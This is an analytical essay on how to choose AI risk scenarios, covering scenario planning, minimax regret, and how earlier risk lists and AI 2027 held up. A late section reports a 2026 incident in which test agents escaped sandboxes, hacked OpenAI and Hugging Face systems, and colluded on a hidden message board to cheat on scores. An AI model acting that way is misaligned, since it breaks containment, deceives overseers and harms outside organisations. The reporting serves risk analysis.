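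The remaining objection is that reserving a place for structural scenarios excludes almost nothing, since almost any AI risk has structural causes. In a later comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke came to doubt whether the label was worth having. He advised simply remembering that things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence, incentives or some mixture of them.

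Instead of relying on the label "structural" to choose scenarios, an analyst can calculate how much of the risk would disappear if the most important single actor became perfectly careful. Suppose each of five racing companies has an independent 10% chance of releasing a disastrous model. The chance of at least one disaster is about 41%. Making one company perfectly safe reduces this only to about 34%, while a rule that halves every company's chance reduces it to about 23%.

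The analyst could reserve places for scenarios in which no single actor can remove more than, say, a quarter of the risk. The cut-off is arbitrary, but it would exclude a scenario about one company's self-driving cars, because that company could remove most of the danger by leaving the emergency brake on. It would allow a scenario about ten equally risky companies that are all under pressure to switch the brake off.

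## Choosing a set of scenarios that covers several futures

An analyst who has reserved places for structural scenarios can still choose scenarios that all share one assumption, such as AI progress staying fast until 2030. If progress slows before then, every scenario on the list will be wrong. Analysts can guard against this by choosing scenarios as a set, a method usually called scenario planning. They pick scenarios that differ on whatever matters most and is hardest to predict, then look for conclusions that hold in all or nearly all of them.

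### The case for leaving out probabilities

Ranking scenarios by expected harm is only as reliable as the probabilities used, and for AI those are poor. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which subject experts and forecasters with strong records debated the risk of extinction from AI. After months of debate the two groups still hadn't converged, although the rules rewarded them for persuading each other. An analyst who divides a budget using one group's figures may spend most of it on the wrong scenarios if the other group is right.

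An analyst who works with a set of futures needs to know much less than one who relies on a single forecast. Two colleagues may disagree about whether AI will be doing most AI research by 2029 but still agree that if it is, developers will need far better protection against theft of their models, and that if it isn't, ordinary fraud and hacking will probably do most of the damage. They can then check whether a plan would work in both cases without settling their disagreement.

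Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, recommend the method to companies that want to build AI as capable as people at a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They also report that there is little evidence that scenarios produced this way come true. This weakness would be serious in a forecast, but it matters less here because the analyst wants a plan that works in several futures and doesn't need any of them to happen exactly as written.

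Scenario planners usually use the word "scenario" to mean the surroundings in which events happen, such as how capable AI is, who controls it, and how well governments cooperate, while people who study particular harms use it to mean the events that lead to a harm. Calling the surroundings "futures" is clearer. An analyst can then put one risk scenario, such as a ransomware attack on a hospital, into each future and see what changes.

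### From drivers to a few futures

The analyst first lists the drivers, meaning the trends and events that could shape the period, and keeps those that are both influential and uncertain. A country's ageing population is influential but fairly predictable, so it belongs in every future. It is uncertain which company will have the most popular chatbot, but for most purposes this hardly matters.

When there are only two drivers, the possible futures fit in a small grid. Koessler and Schuett borrow an example from the energy industry, where conditions for natural gas may be good or bad and the government may direct companies or leave them alone, which gives four futures. Each further driver with two values doubles the number, so five drivers give 32 futures and ten give 1,024.

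Some of these combinations make no sense, and analysts can find them by checking the drivers in pairs. This method is called general morphological analysis. Suppose they decide that AI can't both stay weak and replace most office workers. With five drivers that have two possible values each, that judgement removes eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three drivers can combine in eight ways.

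Checking pairs saves more work as the list grows. In a 2023 study, Kilian and colleagues used 14 drivers with 47 possible values between them. That makes 15,116,544 combinations, too many for anyone to read through, but only about 1,000 pairs of values. They surveyed experts and used a computer to reduce the answers to four futures.

Analysts have to test a plan against combinations of drivers, because testing it against each driver separately leaves some comparisons unresolved. For example, a developer might prefer slow progress to fast progress, and easy safety problems to hard ones, without knowing whether fast progress with easy problems is better than slow progress with hard ones.

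Finally, the analyst chooses a few futures that differ widely. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five, from a new "AI winter" to an "intelligence explosion". The think tank wanted them to be diverse as well as plausible, so that policymakers would have to consider futures other than the one they already expect.

The method has no rule for choosing the drivers, as Koessler and Schuett point out, so the results depend heavily on who takes part. A group of engineers might list ten drivers about computer chips and none about elections.

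### Britain's five futures for 2030

The British government used this method in 2023 to prepare for that year's AI Safety Summit. Its Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts and chose five drivers: capability, ownership and access, safety, how widely people use AI, and geopolitics. According to the office's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), two extremes for each driver gave 32 combinations. The team compared each outcome with every other and cut the list to 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.

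The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), dated January 2024 but published in April 2025, scores each future from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on every driver.

| Driver | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
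| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The team assumed that the British government would introduce no new policies, so that departments could add their own and test them in each scenario. Suppose a ministry wants AI companies to check the identity of anyone who uses a model for hacking-related work. The rule could help in "AI Disrupts the Workforce", where technology firms control the systems. It would do little in "AI Wild West", where many groups, including authoritarian states, run their own systems and criminals can get tools made for them. Making hospitals keep offline backups and practise restoring them would help in both scenarios. If the ministry can afford only one of these policies, the backups are the safer choice, and it can reach that conclusion without deciding which future is more likely.

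The Government Office for Science calls conclusions like this "low regret" and lists three: tackling bias in AI models, spreading AI skills, and strengthening international collaboration. These are reasonable but very broad. It's hard to think of a future in which spreading AI skills would be a bad idea, so a department with too many projects needs a stricter test to choose between them.

The advice about collaboration also partly reflects the choice of futures. None of the five scores above 3 for cooperation, so more cooperation was likely to look helpful. The team deliberately left out any largely benign future because most of the experts it spoke to thought that governments would have to act. As a result, the set is much better for testing whether a safeguard is strong enough than for testing whether an expensive one would be unnecessary.

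### The 2026 revision and the OECD's four paths

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science replaced the set of scenarios. It made job losses a separate driver from the use of AI, bringing the number of drivers to six, and added a future called "Augmented Growth" that scores 5 for both security and cooperation. Progress slows in two of the new futures, continues in another two and accelerates sharply in the fifth, "Take-Off".

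The revision filled one gap but left the set without a future in which AI is very capable and well controlled. In the 2023 set, two futures had the top capability score, with safety scores of 1 and 4. The office merged them into Take-Off, which scores 5 for capability and 1 for both security and cooperation. If a plan fails in Take-Off, an analyst can't easily tell whether the cause was very capable AI, insecure AI or hostile governments. Adding a sixth future with very capable, well-controlled AI would help to separate these causes. It would also suit anyone studying what the people in control might do with such a system.

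A simpler set comes from Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It varies only the capability of AI, along four paths:

- Progress stalls, and AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was when the paper's evidence ends, in October 2025.
- Progress slows, and AI can do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days.
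- Progress continues, and AI can do many professional computer tasks that might take a person a month.
- Progress accelerates, and AI matches or surpasses people in most or all respects.

Hobbs and colleagues divide capability into nine parts, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, and use them to describe variants like "forgetful AI" and "digital-only AI". They assign no probabilities and conclude that the evidence isn't good enough to discount any of the four paths.

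The OECD's range starts lower than the British one, with a complete stall in AI progress. Even with the lowest British score for capability, AI in 2030 writes nearly all code and is substantially more capable than in 2026. An organisation about to sign a long contract for AI services should probably consider a stall as well, but it would have to update the OECD's version, which begins in October 2025. A stall that began now would leave AI at a higher level of capability. The Government Office for Science cites an estimate by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, that by February 2026 the best models could complete software tasks lasting 12 hours about half the time.

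The OECD's four paths also appear in a much larger review, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Kerema and colleagues, 2026), which summarises the evidence on general-purpose AI. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to the project. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, the review presents the four paths as plausible for 2030.

These documents shouldn't count as three independent opinions. The safety report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, and its writing team gave input on the OECD paper. The British office cites both documents and thanks Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, among its outside experts. Their agreement that progress could slow, continue or speed up is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, though they may well be right.

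### How far ahead to look

How far ahead analysts should look depends mainly on how long it takes to respond. A developer that plans to release a model next month can test that model, so it mostly needs detailed scenarios for the next few months. A government considering an AI inspectorate needs to look several years ahead. If passing the law takes two years and hiring and training take another two, a scenario about next spring won't help, because the inspectorate won't exist by then.

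An analyst can compare how long a remedy takes to build with how much warning people would get. If clear signs of a danger would appear one year before the harm, and the remedy takes four years to build, someone has to start work three years before the first sign. That decision has to rest on a scenario, because there's nothing to observe yet. If the signs would appear six years before the harm, the government can wait for them and spend the money on something else.

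Koessler and Schuett recommend that companies write scenarios for several periods, from the next few months to several years, and separate ones for emergencies such as a leaked model. Treating the periods separately makes sense because they call for different methods. An analyst looking three months ahead can take today's models, laws and criminal groups as given and study the details. All of these may change over five years, so a few broad futures are usually more useful for that period than one precise account.

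A set of futures can also go out of date long before the year it describes. The British office published its first set in April 2025 and replaced it 14 months later, although both sets are about 2030. In the second, it focused on outcomes, such as which mental tasks people will still do better than AI, rather than following individual models. That may help the set last longer, but an analyst should still plan to revise it.

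People often call AI risks "near-term" or "long-term" instead of giving a date. Prunkl and Whittlestone argued in 2020 that these labels mix up several separate questions, including how advanced the AI is, when its effects arrive, and how certain and extreme those effects are. For example, if ministries rely on today's chatbots for policy advice, the technology is already here, but the worst damage might not appear for 20 years. An analyst who labels this scenario "near-term" might study it for a year, find little harm and stop too early. A cyberattack, by contrast, could be extreme, uncertain and only months away.

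### The cost of added detail

Every event in a scenario is another thing that might not happen. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%$$

With ten such steps it falls to about 11%. The longer story may still be more convincing, because readers can picture it.

An analyst can recover some of the lost probability by removing steps that the decision doesn't need. If a plan to protect the power grid depends on only the first three steps, the chance that all three happen is about 51%. The last two steps might cover which terrorist group claims responsibility and how the stock market reacts, details that improve the story but don't change the plan.

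The 33% is the probability of this particular story, and its ending may be much more likely. If three independent stories, each with a 33% chance, could all end in a week-long power cut, the chance that at least one of them happens is about 70%. A critic who shows that one detailed scenario is improbable has therefore said little about the danger of a long power cut.

One detailed story is still useful for finding practical gaps. An AI company might write out, hour by hour, what would happen if a model copied itself to an outside server on a Saturday night. It might discover that only two people can cut off the model's access and that both are on the same flight. The story doesn't have to be likely, because the same gap would matter in many other emergencies.

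A detailed story can also show a possible route to a harm to someone who says none exists. Dating the events makes errors easier to find, and people can already check parts of *AI 2027* against what happened. But a single story is not a good basis for a whole research budget, because most of the funded work might be useful only if one early step in the story happens.

### A choice between three projects

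Suppose a research team can take on only one project. It could study cyber misuse, loss of control over AI systems, or incident response, which is how organisations detect and contain many kinds of AI failure. The team gives each project a hypothetical score for how much harm it would prevent if AI progress were slow, steady or fast.

| Project | Slow | Steady | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 8 | 5 | 2 |
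| Loss of control | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Incident response | 5 | 5 | 6 |

No project is best everywhere. One way to choose without probabilities is minimax regret. The regret of a project in a given future is the gap between its score and the best score available in that future:

$$\text{Regret}(a, s) = \max_b V(b, s) - V(a, s)$$

Here *V(a, s)* is the score of project *a* in future *s*, and *b* runs over all the projects. In the slow future, for example, the best score is 8 and incident response scores 5, so its regret is 8 − 5 = 3. The team finds each project's largest regret across the futures and picks the project with the smallest one.

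| Project | Slow | Steady | Fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Loss of control | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Incident response | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Under this rule, the team chooses incident response because it is never far behind the best project. Each of the others could leave the team 8 units worse off than the best project would have.

Now suppose the team is willing to use probabilities, and puts them at 0.2 for slow progress, 0.3 for steady and 0.5 for fast. The average harm averted is:

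- **Cyber misuse:** 0.2 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.1
- **Loss of control:** 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.2
- **Incident response:** 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.5

Loss of control now ranks first because the team gives the slow future, where studying loss of control prevents nothing, less weight than the fast one. Its estimates of what each project would achieve haven't changed.

If the team can divide its budget and benefits are proportional to spending, it can do slightly better under the cautious rule by moving a tenth of the money from incident response to loss of control. This reduces the largest regret from 4 to 3.6. An even split between cyber misuse and loss of control scores 4, 4.5 and 6 in the three futures. Incident response alone scores higher in the first two and the same in the third.

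The team should also be careful with minimax regret because adding a project that it rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose someone proposes a fourth project, on emergency shutdowns of data centres, which would avert 15 units of harm under fast progress and none under steady progress, and would do 2 units of damage under slow progress. Its largest regret is 10, so the team rejects it. But the best score in the fast future is now 15, which raises the largest regret of incident response to 9, while that of loss of control stays at 8. The team therefore switches from incident response to loss of control.

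### Does leaving out probabilities only hide them?

A sceptic could object that the team still relies on probabilities and has only stopped writing them down. The example gives this objection considerable support, because leaving a future off the list has the same effect on the choice as giving it a probability of zero. Under minimax regret, the team would choose loss of control if it left out the slow future, and cyber misuse if it left out the fast one.

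Something similar can happen in real planning. The Government Office for Science describes how the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 set. The department assumed high AI capability and kept three of the five futures. This was a reasonable way to look for pressures on hospitals and care homes. But in "Slow Burn", one of the two futures it dropped, public opposition deters some uses of AI in healthcare. A plan that works in the three futures the department kept could still waste a lot of money in that one.

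Analysts also judge likelihood when they discard combinations. The British office generally assumed that more capable AI would be used more, although it acknowledged that laws, culture or limited access could keep use low. Someone who gave those obstacles more weight would have kept different futures. The office excluded estimates of likelihood from its work, but it still had to decide which futures were plausible.

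Analysts can judge whether a future is likely enough to study without giving it an exact probability, so the objection goes too far if it means they might as well assign one. Someone can be sure that the chance of fast progress is between 5% and 95% without having any good reason to say 50%. That range is enough to put a fast future on the list. An exact figure would only give a false impression of knowledge, and the whole selection of scenarios could end up depending on it.

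The better answer is to work out which probabilities would change the decision. If the team keeps steady progress at 30% and divides the other 70% between slow and fast, the highest average depends on the chance of fast progress:

| Chance of fast progress | Best project on average |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | Cyber misuse |
| 30% to about 42% | Incident response |
| Above about 42% | Loss of control |

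Incident response, the cautious choice, has the highest average only when the chance of fast progress is within a fairly narrow range. If everyone on the team puts that chance somewhere between 45% and 65%, they should study loss of control, and refusing to use probabilities would ignore something they know. If their estimates run from 10% to 65%, incident response is easier to defend. The team could also ask forecasters whether the chance is above or below 42%, which the forecasters may be able to answer even if they can't agree on a number.

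## Where the approaches part, and how earlier choices turned out

Analysts who agree on every detail of a scenario can still disagree about whether to study it, usually over one of four questions: whether smaller events will give warning of the worst harms, whether anyone can judge likelihood well enough to rank scenarios, whether the measurable dangers are the ones that matter, and how early study has to begin. The table shows what analysts using each approach tend to expect.

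| Approach | Do small events come first? | Can people rank by likelihood? | Do measurements capture the danger? | When must study begin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and severity | Not necessarily | Yes | Not fully, but experts can fill the gaps | Once the expected harm justifies it |
| Precedent | Yes | Only where there is a record | Yes, if past harms guide the choice of measure | After the first cases |
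| Screening tests | Not necessarily | No, but a plausible route is enough | Yes | Before a model reaches the threshold |
| Places for structural scenarios | Perhaps, but too gradually to notice | Rarely, because harms feed back into their causes | No, tests of one model miss most of it | Years ahead, while the process is still easy to reverse |
| A set of futures | In some futures | No, but people can tell what is plausible | Not necessarily | As far ahead as the slowest remedy requires |

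### Do smaller events give warning?

An analyst who starts from precedent is betting that a small version of each disaster will happen first and leave time to respond. Whether this is a good bet depends on how common small cases are compared with disasters. Suppose both happen at random, with *s* small cases and *d* disasters a year on average. The chance that a small case comes first, and that at least *t* years then pass before a disaster, is

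$$P = \frac{s}{s+d} \times e^{-dt}$$

If small cases happen once a year and disasters once every ten years, the chance of getting at least a year's notice before a disaster is about 82%. If small cases are as rare as disasters, the chance drops to about 45%.

The first pattern probably fits fraud, because criminals try small sums and often fail. It may not fit engineered viruses, since someone who makes one dangerous virus might not need a second attempt.

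A count of incidents by size, including failures and near misses, would settle this for one type of harm at a time. Precedent is a sound way to choose scenarios if severe harms usually follow smaller ones by a year or more. If investigators keep finding that nothing similar had happened before, analysts will have to rely more on screening tests and on scenarios without precedent. Investigators should also ask who knew about any earlier cases, because a warning helps only if someone acts on it.

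### Can anyone judge likelihood well enough?

Analysts can rank scenarios without exact probabilities, but they need to get the order roughly right. They will be able to partly test the MIT panel's estimates in 2030, because harms of middle severity should be common enough to check. If the risks the panel rated highest have done the most damage by then, the case for ranking will be much stronger, even if there has been no catastrophe.

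Forecasting may also improve before then. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But people who study AI risk mostly need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a harm is if a government passes a rule. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters.

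Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. If governments pass strict rules mainly when danger is already high, harm may be more likely in countries with strict rules, even though the rules reduce it. To rank remedies, an analyst needs to know how much each one would change the risk of harm.

### Do the measurable dangers matter most?

A screening test works only if a model's results are a good guide to what happens outside the test. Sometimes they overstate a risk. In the biology trial, AI made no detectable difference to how many beginners completed the central tasks, which an analyst might not have guessed from the quality of a model's written answers. A test can also miss a risk, since testing one trading model wouldn't show that ten firms depend on it.

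Developers could keep each model's test results and later compare them with the harm people used the model to do. If attacks of a certain kind increase soon after models cross the relevant threshold, and rarely at other times, the test measures the right thing. Analysts who reserve places for structural scenarios expect many serious harms to come from outside the tested categories. If they are right, a developer that keeps improving its existing tests is putting its effort in the wrong place.

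### How early must study begin?

Analysts who start from precedent can begin late, while those who study structural scenarios think they may need to begin years before anything goes wrong. They disagree partly about how fast AI will improve. In late 2026, the AI commentator Zvi wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that he saw a substantial chance that AI able to automate all AI research would arrive in 2027. He argued that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or has no fallback if the crucial events come later. The reasoning for choosing a set of futures is similar.

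Past cases can help settle whether to wait for a capability to be demonstrated before working on a safeguard. Researchers could measure how long serious misuse took to follow the first demonstration of each capability, and compare that with how long the safeguard took to build. If misuse usually came before a safeguard could be built, waiting for a demonstration means starting too late.

### The 2018 list of malicious uses

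*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is one of the best-known early attempts to choose scenarios. After a 2017 workshop in Oxford, its 26 authors described 19 kinds of attack that AI might make possible or worse within about five years, so by early 2023. They warned that these were not definitive forecasts and gave no probabilities, so we can compare the list with events but can't calculate a score for it.

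| Kind of attack | Domain | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent messages tailored to each victim | Digital | Occurred |
| Impersonation on a video call | Digital | Came late: in the best-known case, reported in 2024, a firm lost about $25 million in Hong Kong |
| Software that finds and exploits flaws by itself | Digital | Came late in its strongest form, in 2026 |
| Ransomware that infects hundreds of millions of devices | Digital | No known case |
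| Cleaning robot that assassinates a minister | Physical | No known case |
| Fake video of a national leader | Political | Occurred: in 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling soldiers to surrender |
| Personalised messages that sway voters | Political | Attempted, but with little sign of a large effect |
| Automated surveillance of dissidents | Political | Already under way in some countries by 2018 |

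The digital scenarios have held up best. Criminals had to choose between sending a crude message to millions of people and a convincing one to a few, and Brundage and colleagues expected AI to weaken that trade-off. It's hard to tell when this began to happen. In 2018 they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, although 62% of people surveyed at a security conference had expected one within a year. They also pointed out that investigators may be unable to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a successful phishing email, so some attacks may have happened earlier than they seem to have.

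Their most dramatic digital scenario has still not happened. In it, criminals use AI to improve a piece of ransomware, and tens of millions of people pay €300 each to recover their files, for a total of at least €6 billion. Ransomware wasn't among the ten types of internet crime with the largest reported losses in 2025, according to IC3, the FBI's centre for internet crime complaints, even though the tenth type accounted for only $282 million.

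The physical scenarios look weakest. Drones have become common weapons of war, but the list was mostly about terrorists and lone attackers, and nothing like the assassin robot seems to have appeared. Brundage and colleagues had noticed that much of robotics was improving far more slowly than image recognition or game playing, and could have used this to put later dates on the physical attacks.

The list's biggest limitation is that it covers only cases in which someone uses or subverts AI to harm someone else. Brundage and colleagues called races between developers and conflicts between fast autonomous weapons "real, important, and urgent", but left them, along with mass unemployment, for others to study. This was a sensible way to keep the report manageable, but an organisation that adopted the list as its whole research agenda would have had no structural scenarios and none in which a model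 did damage without anyone asking it to.

### A ranking of AI crimes and the FBI's figures

Researchers at University College London went further and ranked their scenarios. In February 2019 they brought together 31 people from universities, business, the police and other public bodies for two days, and published the results in 2020. Small groups sorted possible crimes by harm to victims (*H*), profit to the criminal (*P*), achievability (*A*) and difficulty of defeat (*D*), looking up to 15 years ahead. The researchers then combined the ratings for 18 crimes:

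$$\text{Threat} = \min(A + D,\; H + P)$$

A crime's threat score is the lower of two sums, harm plus profit and achievability plus difficulty of defeat, so a terrible crime can't rank high if nobody could carry it out. Zero is average for each rating. For example, a crime rated +2, +1, −1 and 0 on those four measures, in that order, has sums of +3 and −1, so its threat score is −1.

Impersonation by fake audio or video ranked first. The other five crimes in the top group were using driverless vehicles as weapons, tailored phishing, disrupting AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news.

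The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) offers a partial check, because the bureau counted AI-linked fraud separately for the first time. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of more than $893 million. They made up about 2% of the year's complaints and 4% of its $20.9 billion in losses. Their average loss was about $40,000, compared with about $21,000 for all complaints.

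This doesn't show that AI doubles what a criminal can steal. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of the AI-linked losses to investment scams, which tend to involve large sums with or without AI. The FBI also thinks its AI figures may be too low, and victims don't notice good fakes.

Investment scams weren't on the workshop's list, partly because the two lists sort crimes differently. The delegates sorted mostly by technique, while the FBI sorts by the story the victim believed. If criminals fake a video of a famous investor to sell worthless shares, the crime is impersonation on the workshop's list and an investment scam on the FBI's. On a generous reading, then, the workshop's first choice, impersonation, was a good one. The FBI's figures also include calls that use cloned voices to fake a relative's emergency, which clearly count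 as impersonation.

The rest of the top group is harder to judge. No well-known terrorist attack has used a driverless car, but the 15 years don't end until 2034. Tables of fraud losses don't include fake news, and blackmail victims often keep quiet. The delegates put AI-driven cyberattacks in the middle group because they weren't sure that criminals could carry them out. That ranking looks too low now that OpenAI has a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity.

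The organisers acknowledged that the news had influenced the delegates, who were worried about disinformation and election interference. A story about AI-written text broke during the workshop. Analysts who repeat the exercise could collect the ratings twice, a few months apart, to see which change with the news.

### AI 2027, graded by two of its authors

A scenario with dates is easier to check than a ranking. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described month by month how AI might become superintelligent, and aimed for predictive accuracy. (The year 2027 was their single most likely date, and their median dates were somewhat later.)

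Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in February 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, something the scenario expected after 12 months would take about 18. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

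The average combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on a coding benchmark would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario's leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the graders estimated the real lead at two months or less.

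The method of averaging also affects the result. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first to stop that subject from dominating. If they had counted every prediction equally, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%.

In July 2026 they added a note that put the pace at about 75%. A month later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave a range of 70–90%. Some of that rise may come from dropping the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, including the one about a coding score, which had done badly. They also recorded new misses. China had not consolidated its AI projects as it does in the scenario, and their largest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, at least on the survey they had chosen.

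Authors who grade themselves can choose what to include and how to weight it. These authors at least published their workings and admitted an error in one of their graphs. The error affected whether AI's progress on long coding tasks counted as on pace or a third too slow.

Outsiders disagree about whether forecasters have underestimated or overestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with earlier forecasts. He found that superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, underestimated it most, along with the public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than *AI 2027* projected, and that the gap is growing.

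These findings are compatible. Progress can be faster than most people expected but slower than in *AI 2027*, and models can improve faster on benchmarks than in messy everyday work. Superforecasters usually give lower probabilities of disaster than specialists do, which was one reason for discounting the MIT panel. Todd's result weakens that reason, but it doesn't show that the panel was right, because someone who predicts well what AI will be able to do may still misjudge what people will do with it.

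AI Futures Project has since updated its timelines again, after a report from METR, and Zvi describes the update as a move towards shorter timelines. The grades so far mostly concern capabilities, money and computing power. The part of *AI 2027* that matters most for choosing risk scenarios comes later in the story, when AI systems deceive their developers and escape human control.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

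In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face's. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that their actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

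Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the incident. In a short summary, Greenblatt (2026) says it involved about 1,200 agents. They were supposed to work separately, but they shared an unapproved message board and cooperated for days to get a better score by cheating.

Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that models under test had reached other organisations' systems. The problem is therefore not peculiar to one company.

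Whether earlier lists included this event depends on how many of its details they had to cover. The 2018 report covered automated hacking, but only by people who meant harm, and the crime workshop's list had the same gap. A year before the breach, the EU's Code of Practice had put loss of control on every signatory's list, but that category is broad enough to fit almost any incident in which a model acted against its instructions.

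OpenAI's Preparedness Framework came closest to a scenario in which many agents secretly help one another, but it contained no worked-out version. The 2025 version's cybersecurity entry mentioned that a capable model might bypass its sandbox, and long-range autonomy was on the framework's research list. Chin's method of varying one feature at a time could have produced the multi-agent scenario by replacing a single agent with a thousand.

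A better list might not have prevented the breach, though. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) argues that the guardrails the company uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had a relevant safeguard but wasn't using it where the danger arose. It needed a scenario defined partly by location, in which a hazardous model was loose in the company's research systems and no customer was involved.

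Smaller events also preceded the breach, as someone who relies on precedent would hope. According to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the behaviour emerged more than two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, and failed to act on others. But these events happened inside one company, where an outside analyst couldn't see them, and two months is very little time to study a problem and build a remedy.

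Most of what the public knows about those two months comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to rerun the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and find out how often similar incidents happened during training. That count could help show whether small events usually precede large ones.

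One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the breach was a major warning shot and might be the last. The first claim is easy to accept. The second is a prediction that more capable agents will either hide their behaviour better or do far more damage next time. A long series of small, visible incidents would be evidence against this prediction. A quiet period would be harder to interpret, because agents could have become either safer or better at hiding what they do.

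### Hindsight and forecasts that prevent themselves

It's tempting to go back to an old list, find the entry that came true and conclude that its authors saw the future. But a long list will nearly always contain a hit. If each of the 19 attacks in the 2018 report had an independent 15% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - 0.85^{19} \approx 95\%$$

We would expect about three hits from a list on which every entry was unlikely. If each of the 1,725 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository had only a 1% chance, we would expect about 17 hits.

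Vague entries make it easier to claim afterwards that a list predicted an event. Before their workshop, the London researchers sorted examples of AI and crime under a dozen labels, including "AI blowback". Someone determined to find a prediction of the Hugging Face breach could point to that label, but it wouldn't have helped anyone prepare.

A fairer method is to write down in advance what would count as a hit, and then grade every forecast. The annual State of AI Report does this with its own forecasts. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for those that were partly right. A forecast counts as a miss if the event happens after the deadline, which is strict but suits someone who has to decide when to begin work.

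Even a complete score should allow for difficulty, because forecasters can score highly by predicting things that everybody expects. Lifland and Kokotajlo point out that one passage of *AI 2027*, about companies writing down rules for their models' behaviour, was already true when they published it. An analyst should also count the important events missing from a list, since grading only the entries won't reveal them.

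A scenario can also look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose a type of attack has a 20% chance of happening within five years. A report describes it, companies build a safeguard, and the chance falls to 2%. The attack will probably not happen in that time, and critics will remember the report as alarmist.

Five quiet years can't tell us whether the critics are right. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that the safeguard is holding back a real danger and that the attack was never possible. The quiet period had a 98% chance of happening in the first case and a 100% chance in the second, so the probability that the danger was real becomes

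$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.98}{0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 49.5\%$$

It has hardly moved from 50%. Attacks that the safeguard stopped would be better evidence, as would a comparison of companies that installed it with similar ones that didn't. Without such evidence, "we prevented it" is as hard to check as "it was never going to happen", and the absence of a disaster isn't enough reason to accept either claim.

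Lifland and colleagues now partly address this problem by forecasting what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slow it down, perhaps because a scenario frightened them, the delay won't count as an error. But this also gives the forecasters an excuse if progress is slow for some other reason. They could limit this by stating beforehand which government actions would count as a slowdown and roughly how many months each would add to the forecast.
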